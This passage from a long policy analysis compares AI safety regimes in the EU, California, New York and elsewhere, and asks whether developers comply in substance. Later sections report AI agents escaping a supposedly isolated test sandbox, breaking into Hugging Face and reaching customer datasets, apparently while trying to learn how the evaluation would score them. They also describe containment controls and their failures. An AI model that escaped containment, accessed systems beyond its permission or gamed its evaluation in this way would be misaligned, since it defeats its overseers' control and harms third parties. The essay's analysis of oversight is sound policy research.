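| In force | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | January 2026 | Due in January 2027 |
| Main threshold | 10^25 computing operations | 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Much as in California |
| Safety framework | Goes to the AI Office, with a public summary where needed | Public, apart from sensitive details | Public, much as in California |
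| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

One document could meet most of these requirements. Each regime expects a developer to explain which dangerous abilities it tests for, what safeguards it uses, how it protects its models, and who is responsible inside the company. A framework written for the EU's stricter rules would cover most of California's requirements, though it may need additions because California also requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from using models inside the company. A framework written only for California could leave out manipulation, because California's law focuses on incidents that could kill or seriously injure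 more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

Incident reports are easier to combine than the table suggests. A company that reports an incident to New York within 72 hours has already gathered most of the facts California requires within 15 days. For the most severe incidents, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, the code sets a shorter limit of two days. A company with a single reporting team would probably plan for the shortest deadline but send each government only the incidents that government's law covers.

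Companies may nevertheless prefer to keep several documents. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for California's law alongside its existing safety policy. California can fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a lawyer would want that framework to promise only what the law requires and leave more ambitious commitments in a policy that the company can change. The company can still use the same tests for both documents.

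The European code and California's law both drew on the companies' own frameworks, and New York followed California, so European pressure does not explain these similarities well. Companies had also paid for the testing before any law required it, which made legislation easier to accept.

### Companies that cite the AI Act

The broadest figures on the EU AI Act's influence on companies come from the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which analysed the public disclosures of 2,973 companies. Hajdari, in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that 13% had a formal AI governance framework. Of those, 53% referred to the Act, and 47% of the companies that did were headquartered outside the EU.

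The last percentage attracted the attention, but it applies to a small group. Thirteen per cent of the 2,973 companies is about 386, 53% of those is about 205, and 47% of those is about 96. So about 3% of the sample were companies from outside the EU that cited the Act, and 35% of these, or about 34, were American.

The starting figure may also be a little high. Digital Watch's *Responsible AI gaps highlighted in UNESCO and Thomson Reuters Foundation report* cites a March 2026 report from the same project, in which 10% of companies had publicly committed to an AI governance framework. If the later percentages still held, the number of foreign companies citing the Act would fall to about 74.

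Citing the Act also doesn't show that a company follows it voluntarily. Hajdari writes that nearly half of the citing companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act, but a company's headquarters don't determine whether the Act applies to it. An American software firm that sells a hiring program in Spain must follow the Act for that program, and it may mention the Act in its annual report only to warn investors. The Foundation itself found the effect concentrated where market incentives were strongest. To find voluntary adoption, researchers would need to identify companies that apply the Act's rules to customers it does not protect.

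Hajdari also dates the duties for high-risk systems to August 2026, but *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from the Act, notes that the Digital Omnibus has postponed them. Companies that cited these duties in their disclosures were therefore describing preparations or plans for rules that did not yet bind them.

The Foundation's other results show that those preparations are uneven. Non-EU companies that cited the Act did better than EU companies on having an AI plan, board oversight and openness about data. Companies that cite a foreign law probably have large compliance departments, so the difference may reflect their size more than European influence. Only 12.4% of companies worldwide required a person to review individual AI decisions, and nearly half of those had not worked out how to do it. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels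 Times, predicts that the cost of running separate governance systems will push companies towards the European standard. That is plausible for a board committee or a set of model tests, which a company sets up only once, but human review costs money for every decision.

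## AI rules written jointly

Vietnam's legislators copied definitions from the AI Act, but Vietnam had no vote on the Act. Governments that write a rule together have a different reason to follow it, because they may see it as partly their own or trust the people who drafted it.

### What makes a shared rule worth accepting

This kind of legitimacy can come from participation, expertise, a fair procedure or a visible benefit. ICAO's aviation standards draw on all four. Specialists draft them, member states can comment on the drafts, and a government that can't meet a standard may file a notice of the difference instead of pretending to comply. Participating countries' airlines can also fly abroad more easily. Foreign pressure still helped enforce the standards in Thailand, but it would probably have met more resistance if Thailand had regarded them as American rules.

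These sources of legitimacy can conflict. Twenty specialists would probably write a better test for dangerous AI abilities than 193 diplomats, but a government with no specialist among them may distrust the result. Negotiators can also attract more countries by asking less of each, but the resulting rule then changes little.

### The Council of Europe and privacy law

Lee Bygrave, a law professor at the University of Oslo, thinks the fame of the Brussels Effect has obscured a "Strasbourg effect", named after the seat of the Council of Europe. Bennett summarises the argument in *The Globalization of Convention 108*. Bygrave considers the modernised Convention 108 a shorter and clearer model than EU law, which has grown into a complicated body of rules and court decisions. A country outside Europe can also join the convention as a full party, but under EU law it can only apply for an adequacy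 decision.

The argument has some historical support. The EU's directive came 14 years after the convention and built on its principles, so a government that copied the directive also copied much of the convention.

The membership figures are less favourable. In *Implementing Convention 108+*, Greenleaf counts 55 parties, eight of them from outside the Council of Europe. The Council's *Parties* page shows only one other outside country, Burkina Faso, whose request to join reached a formal opinion. All eight had passed a privacy law before they joined, Uruguay five years earlier and Argentina nineteen, so membership did not cause their first laws, though the convention's text may have influenced them. The Council began to promote membership outside Europe only in 2008, so for most of the treaty's history it was open to the rest of the world mainly in theory.

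Nine countries outside Europe hold an EU adequacy decision, almost the same number as have joined Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Only Argentina and Uruguay have done both, and each received its adequacy decision before joining. The other seven received theirs without joining. The Council of Europe's *national information* page lists Canada, Japan and the United States as observers, and Brazil, Israel, New Zealand and South Korea as non-parties.

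The content of the laws also points to EU influence. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2012 study that checked 33 privacy laws outside Europe for ten features that the EU directive had added to the older international texts. Nineteen had at least seven of the ten, and thirteen had at least nine. The Council of Europe had adopted some of these features in 2001, but by then it was following the EU.

Bygrave's claims about ideas are better supported than his claims about membership. He also expects the EU to use adequacy decisions to promote the modernised convention, so even his preferred route would depend partly on market leverage.

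Joint rules are also slow to change. In 2017 PACE, the Council's parliamentary assembly, warned that disagreements over how the modernised convention would take effect endangered the project. The text opened for signature in October 2018 and needs 38 ratifications to take effect. Moldova's was only the 34th, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026).

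The Council's Budapest Convention on cybercrime has spread much further. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). The Council has 46 members, so at least 36 parties come from outside it. CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws* reports that about 85% of states have drawn on the treaty when drafting their own laws. That figure comes from the Council and includes loose borrowing, but it is still far higher than the share of states that joined Convention 108.

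The most likely reason is that joining the Budapest Convention brings a more visible benefit. Member countries can ask each other's police to preserve and hand over electronic evidence, which their own police need in ordinary fraud cases. Joining Convention 108 brings a government few comparable gains, and it gives citizens rights against that government.

### The AI convention

In September 2024 the Council of Europe opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature. It covers public authorities, companies acting for them and, more loosely, other companies. According to the Council of Europe, states must give people enough information to challenge a decision that an AI system made or strongly influenced, and a body to complain to. States must also make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and assess the risks AI systems pose to human rights, democracy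 and the rule of law.

All 46 member states took part in the drafting, along with the EU and eleven other states, including the United States, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and Peru. Hoxtell (2025) interviewed participants for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* and found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The Commission wanted the treaty to cover private companies unless a state opted out. American negotiators could accept binding rules only for government uses, because Congress had passed no general AI law. Canada, Japan and Britain supported the American position, and the final text lets each state choose how to deal with companies.

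The Americans wanted national security uses included, partly so that governments that abuse AI could not join without accepting limits, but EU member states insisted on excluding those uses. Each of the two strongest negotiators therefore removed something the other wanted.

Sixty-eight representatives of campaign groups, universities and industry attended the plenary meetings, but governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text, whose documents were classified. Campaigners still secured a requirement for impact assessments. China, India and Russia were absent and few poorer countries took part, which Hoxtell calls a legitimacy gap.

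By 23 October 2026 the treaty had 21 signatories, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database. Fifteen are European states outside the EU, five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay, and the last is the EU itself. The EU's 27 members have not signed separately, so they count as one signatory. The EU is the only signatory to have ratified the treaty, which it did in May 2026. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Council of Europe, 2025). Hoxtell thinks American ratification is highly unlikely under President Trump.

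This is slow but not unusual. Convention 108 had two ratifications at the same age and took almost five years to come into force.

The AI convention does not seem to have changed any country's law. The EU declared when it ratified that it would meet its obligations towards companies through the AI Act, which it had already passed. Norway promised to apply the treaty's principles to companies, but it is adopting the AI Act anyway. Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". Canada signed a month after its AI bill had lapsed, and Japan signed three months before passing an AI law without penalties.

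The Council may have more influence through training. It has published a voluntary method that any country can use to assess an AI system's effect on human rights, and in June 2025 it taught the method to about 100 people from 30 countries.

The treaty does little about the risks that worry frontier developers. It exempts national defence, and it exempts research and development unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It covers a welfare office that uses AI to refuse benefits, but mostly does not cover a developer checking whether an unreleased model could help someone make a weapon.

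### Summits and the promises made at Seoul

Governments discussed those risks at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main statement | What it produced |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | A warning of possible catastrophic harm; an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | A plan to agree risk thresholds; safety promises from 16 companies |
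| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India but not the United States or Britain | A statement on inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, Britain and China | A voluntary declaration on sharing the benefits of AI |

As more countries signed, the statements dealt less with safety. At Seoul, ministers agreed to propose thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be severe, in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained none. The New Delhi summit gave much more attention to access to computing power and AI in local languages, which matter more to most of the countries that attended. Switzerland plans to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

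The companies' promises at Seoul were more specific than the governments'. Each company agreed to publish a framework, set its own thresholds for intolerable risk, and hold back any model it could not keep below them. The signatories included Zhipu AI of China and G42 of the United Arab Emirates as well as the main American developers, so the promises covered companies that neither California nor the EU could easily regulate.

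It is hard to name a law that a government passed because of a summit declaration. The best candidate for an indirect effect is the Seoul promises, which helped make it normal for developers to publish safety frameworks. When California made frameworks compulsory, its legislators noted that large developers had already adopted them voluntarily. But developers began publishing frameworks before Seoul, so California could have written much the same law without the summit.

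### Government safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced institutes to test advanced models at the time of the Bletchley summit. In November 2024 they formed a network with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network's authority comes from expertise. Before it launched, members tested the same published model and learned how small differences in method could change the results. Governments need to know this before they can rely on one another's tests.

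The network cannot make a developer submit a model. The British institute relies on agreements with companies, and the European AI Office's power to demand access comes from the AI Act. Membership has not protected the institutes from domestic politics either. In 2025 Britain replaced "safety" with "security" in its institute's name, and the United States renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The network then dropped "safety" from its name too. China is not a member, and Kenya is the only African member.

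A shared test could still make laws converge without a treaty. If the institutes agreed on how to measure whether a model can plan a cyberattack, for instance, regulators in Brussels and Sacramento could both accept the result. Countries would then follow a joint rule even though their legislatures had passed different laws.

### The United Nations and China's proposal

Participation is widest at the UN. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance for all member states. The first dialogue is in Geneva in July 2026. The panel reviews evidence on AI's risks and benefits, but its mandate bars it from prescribing policy. The dialogue ends with a summary by its chairs, so a government can attend without agreeing to anything.

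The United States opposed even this, voting in February 2026 against appointing the panel's members. The appointments passed by 117 votes to 2. American officials have said they reject centralised global governance of AI.

In July 2025 Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably to be based in Shanghai, to coordinate governance and help poorer countries gain access to AI. The proposal offers those countries a visible benefit, which the early safety summits mostly did not. But it set no safety duties for developers, so a government could join to gain access to AI without having to change its laws.

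### Limits on capability

The newest proposal comes from Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, who suggested on 30 November 2026 that AI developers agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time.

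An agreement like this needs a measure that rivals can compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a text has N words and the model gave probability pᵢ to each word that came next, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model might score 2. Because a lower score means a more capable model, a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity on an agreed text.

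Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. That can make a model better at programming without making it much better at predicting text, so a developer could build more dangerous models while staying within the limit.

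The legal thresholds have a similar weakness. Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California and South Korea use. Rules based on a single number need frequent revision, which companies could do faster than legislatures.

The two American companies discussing the proposed limit have expertise, but the limit would affect everyone, and no government or Chinese developer has joined the discussions. Competitors who agree to hold back products may also face legal challenges under competition law. The limit would need outside inspectors, since each company would profit from breaking the agreement while the others kept it.

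### Vague, slow and late to invite

Critics are largely right that joint rules are vague, and the AI convention's vagueness was deliberate. Germany, France and the European Commission, among others, preferred a treaty that many states would join to a stricter one. The EU gave up little, because its members already had the AI Act. Campaigners who wanted the treaty to protect people elsewhere lost more, because a state can meet a duty to promote "reliability" by publishing guidance that nobody has to follow.

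Slow drafting matters less for principles than for technical rules. The Council of Europe began its work on AI in 2019, when chatbots were much less capable, but a right to challenge an automated decision is still as relevant now. A rule about which models need testing, and for what, can go out of date within a year.

The poorest countries usually join after the rules are drafted. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, belonged to none of seven international AI initiatives outside the UN. ITIF makes a similar complaint about European rules, citing the Cartagena Protocol of 2000, a treaty on genetically modified organisms, as an example of the EU turning its preferences into global rules. This is a poor example, because many African and Asian governments had pressed for strict rules in those negotiations. Developing countries can shape a treaty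 when they are present from the start and negotiate as a group. Uruguay is the only developing country outside Europe to have signed the AI convention, although Hoxtell reports that Brazil, Ghana and others have shown interest in observing the Council's work.

### Whether taking part raises compliance

The best evidence that taking part in rule-making changes behaviour comes from the laboratory. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), the economists Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each gained by cheating a partner who cooperated. Groups voted on whether to fine cheats, but a computer decided at random whether to use the vote or impose a result itself. The same fine produced more cooperation when the players had chosen it than when the computer imposed it. The random choice matters because groups that vote for fines may be more cooperative to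 begin with.

It is harder to test whether governments follow rules they helped write. European states tend to ratify Council of Europe treaties in the first years after they open, which suggests that governments involved in the negotiations follow through, but ratifying is only a promise to comply. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein studied IMF members that had formally agreed not to restrict payments for trade. They restricted payments less than other members, but much of the difference arose because countries already less likely to restrict payments were more likely to sign.

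The United States helped to write the rule on identifying the owners of shell companies, but that did not make American incorporation agents follow it. The figures on cookie compliance among EU members are weak evidence either way, because the older members that helped to write the rules are also richer, and wealth could explain any difference.

Another difficulty is that states may write only rules they already follow. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that high compliance with a treaty may mean only that it required little. The EU could ratify the AI convention without changing any of its rules for companies, so its compliance will be almost automatic.

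## Whether AI safety rules are followed in substance

Aviation inspectors can read a regulator's files and see whether anyone followed up on a faulty aircraft. Compliance with AI safety rules is harder to check. The rules require a developer to look for dangers in a new model and act on what it finds, sometimes by holding back a product that cost a great deal to build. Most of that work happens inside the company, before anyone else can use the model.

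### From a document to a decision

Suppose a law requires developers to guard against models that could carry out serious cyberattacks. The law protects people only if the developer publishes a framework that lists what it will test for, then runs tests good enough to reveal the danger. The results also have to change a decision, and someone outside the company has to be able to confirm it. At every step, a developer can comply on paper but not in substance.

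| Step | Substantive compliance | Paper compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Names the abilities it will test for and the result that would stop a release | Promises "appropriate measures" |
| Run the tests | Tests the model before staff or customers rely on it | Tests an earlier version, or tests after release |
| Detect the danger | Skilled testers try hard to draw out the ability | Uses a test too easy or too narrow to show it |
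| Change a decision | Adds a safeguard, delays the model or stops training | Rewrites the threshold |
| Let an outsider confirm it | An evaluator sees the evidence and publishes freely | The company picks the evidence and edits the findings |

Weaknesses at different steps compound. If a developer tests 90% of its dangerous models in time, detects the danger in 60% of those and acts on 70% of the warnings, it acts on only about 38% of its dangerous models. A better-written framework would not by itself raise that figure.

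### Grades for frameworks and promises

Researchers have mostly graded what companies publish. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists what companies' safety frameworks share. The shared elements include testing schedules and conditions for halting development if a dangerous ability appears before the safeguards are ready.

AI companies' safety commitments vary greatly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%, while the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would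 score 54%, so most could do much better by copying their rivals.

The researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a young field. The scores also rate a framework's text, so a score can fall while the company's conduct stays the same. This could happen if lawyers who fear California's fines for broken promises make the framework vaguer.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on public evidence that they had kept eight promises made to the Biden administration, starting in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven of the sixteen, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights from theft. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, and companies have good reason to keep security measures secret. But the White House had set up no way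 to monitor the promises, so nobody could tell whether a company that scored zero was protecting its weights in secret or neglecting to protect them.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded AI developers partly on their conduct. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and the Chinese developers Zhipu AI and DeepSeek failed.

Companies have also begun to write documents for regulators. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to show how it meets California's law and the EU's code of practice, and kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for its own decisions. The new framework applies its risk process to models the company has released, but covers models in internal use only in some cases, where they might get around oversight. Two months later, OpenAI's most serious known incident began during an internal test.

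### Whether the tests would find the danger

A test stops being informative once models get nearly everything right. If one model solves 48 of 50 tasks and its successor solves 49, the successor could be slightly better or far better. Anthropic has reached this point with its best task-based tests of whether AI could automate research, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of the company's report. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also conclude that abilities relevant to AI research are growing and becoming harder to measure in public models from several developers.

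Developers then rely on softer evidence, such as surveys of their own staff. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR (2026) found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but because of other evidence, so someone who read only Anthropic's report would have reached the right conclusion without good grounds for it.

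Outside testers also depend on what a company gives them. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on the company's scores on 212 benchmarks, its answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR could also use the model for ten business days. Anthropic paid nothing for the work and could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

A safeguard can also be in a company's framework but missing from its product. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, which works out to roughly 400,000 unfiltered chats a day. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself in August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz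 credits the company for revealing alarming things that it did not have to publish. That is fair, but a competent inspector would have looked for this gap in the first week.

### How fast Anthropic's research was speeding up

AI that speeds up AI research worries safety researchers because it could produce dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. Anthropic's safety policy therefore has a threshold for it. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described a significant speed-up that fell short of a factor of two. It was less sure in a confidential version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

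METR published its findings on 5 November. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, it agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Its longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, found that the models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3, so Anthropic's public number was defensible. But the public version left out the company's doubt about whether the figure was above or below two.

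On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share listing that it had met the threshold, though it based this on what it expected from future models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. Outsiders can see that the company changed its statement, but they have much less evidence of whether it changed its safeguards or training plans as a result. A developer that writes its own threshold can also revise it, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report.

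METR's access was unusually good, and its terms had improved. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an earlier and lighter review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under an agreement that let Anthropic veto publication, although the company redacted nothing. By November METR could tell readers when Anthropic had removed something important. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that these removals made METR's work harder to check.

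### OpenAI's break-in and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities in what it believed was a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part over two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face believes the agents were looking for the test's answers, while METR's August investigation found that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation would score them.

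The test did reveal a dangerous ability, but through a break-in at another company. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was slowing development because of the break-in and early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning and tightened its sandboxes. This is one of the clearest cases of a developer's own framework affecting an expensive decision.

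The tighter sandboxes failed in September, when a research model gained limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It has since described new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Training now runs without a live internet connection, and 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a job stops automatically if monitors detect a model online. Staff can halt the output of research models within 35 seconds.

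OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead, like those nuclear operators write for reactors. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, the company said developers should have to produce safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. So far OpenAI both writes the case and decides whether it is good enough.

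On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports his claim that the company deceived the public about its safety and knowingly developed models without the necessary safeguards. A company spokesman replied that the suit singled OpenAI out for a problem that every major developer had identified. No court has ruled on the claims. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators.

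### What produced each change

| Change | Most likely main cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI slows training, August | Its own judgement after a public incident | It cited its own framework, six days before the EU's first formal requests |
| OpenAI pauses training, September | Its own judgement | It acted after a new containment failure, ten days before California's subpoena |
| OpenAI introduces safety cases, autumn | Its own judgement, with legal pressure growing | It published guidelines before the lawsuit but after regulators had begun asking questions |
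| OpenAI acknowledges over 80 incidents | Law | It gave investigators a higher number than it gave the public |
| Anthropic says it has met its threshold, November | Outside scrutiny | The filing came five days after METR's findings |

The dates don't show why OpenAI acted, because a company may act early to avoid a lawsuit it expects. OpenAI was also under pressure from the public and its own staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions resignations, former researchers' warnings and disclosures about the break-ins. It also reports that OpenAI was short of computing power, so a pause in training may have set the company back less than usual.

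Market access explains little of this. European officials did raise the possibility of recalling models, but only after OpenAI had first slowed down.

### What regulators can see

The EU's powers to demand information and test models are the strongest on paper. The Commission can test a model if the developer's answers are inadequate or if it suspects a serious risk, and can fine a developer that refuses to answer or gives false information.

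The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, with additional questions for the most capable models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports more than 30 recipients, some of whom were asked about safety and others about copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

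OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the office judged them insufficient. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office's questions cover whether models run in environments they can't escape, how outsiders evaluate them, and how the companies monitor the models' use. By early December the Commission had not announced a fine, an evaluation of its own or a restriction on any model.

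It may lack the authority to examine where the incidents began. The AI Act does not apply to research and testing before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites say this exempts the July test. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the same doubt. There are also good arguments that the Act does apply. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, and a break-in at another company can fairly be described that way. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run, and developers of the most capable models must manage risks throughout that life. No court has decided whether the exemption applies.

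Staffing also limits how closely the AI Office can check companies. When the Commission set up the office in 2024, it planned for about 140 people in five units, only one of which deals with AI safety. METR spent eleven weeks on one question at one company, using interviews and confidential data, whereas the AI Office wrote to more than 30 companies about subjects ranging from copyright to containment. The office has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, and it has opened channels for whistleblowers and for companies that build on other developers' models.

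California can compel answers too, but it used older laws to do so. Xinhua describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, and neither is under the state's new frontier law. That law may not cover this incident well, because a loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or injury, and the theft of credentials and datasets injured nobody. The California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) instead presents the case as being about the public bearing the consequences of unsafe experiments.

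The penalties in the suit are small by OpenAI's standards. Attorney General Bonta is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by both, the total would be $400,000. Bonta also wants a court to order OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and to change its practices, and either could matter far more.

Two senators introduced a federal bill in September that would create a permanent AI Safety Board, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). Under the bill, an eleven-month violation could cost more than $80 million, compared with California's maximum of $1 million. OpenAI says it wants mandatory national rules, and it has supported California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors.

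### The conditions that fail for AI

In banking, company registration and aviation, market leverage tended to change conduct when outsiders could observe it, rechecked it and could withdraw access, and when someone in the country gained from compliance. AI safety rules only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | EU AI Office | California | METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe conduct | Yes for released models; disputed for internal testing | By subpoena, so far after an incident | Closely, where the developer agrees |
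| Check repeatedly | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule | Several times a year at willing companies |
| Withdraw access | Yes, in law | No, though a court can order changes | No |

No single outsider has all three. METR has seen the most, but it has no power to compel developers. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which agreed to be studied. Other developers took no part, and any of the four could decline next time. By contrast, an airline regulator that refuses an American inspection can expect its airlines to be denied new routes.

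The EU would hurt itself if it carried out its threat to withdraw access, and the same problem undermined outside pressure on Thai banks. American services account for almost all the chatbot traffic in Europe, and European businesses build products on the same models. A recall would interrupt their work and probably provoke a reaction from Washington. The threat would be more credible against a new model that European companies do not yet depend on.

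Domestic support is the weakest condition. A better regulator helped Thai and Indian airlines expand, so they had a reason to want one. A developer that passes a strict review gains nothing comparable, and may fall behind a rival that skipped it. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI described its own pause as a competitive disadvantage. Those who do gain from strict reviews include companies that AI agents might attack, business customers who need reliable models, and the developers' own safety staff. Safety staff know the most, but they lose access to the evidence if they resign.

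Duties are much easier to enforce when they cost developers little. Disconnecting a training run from the internet is cheap compared with the run itself, and an inspector could check OpenAI's 35-second limit by ordering a halt and timing it. Withholding a finished model could cost a developer billions of dollars. A regulator checking the developer's release decision would also have to judge disputed estimates, such as whether research has sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3, using evidence the developer controls.
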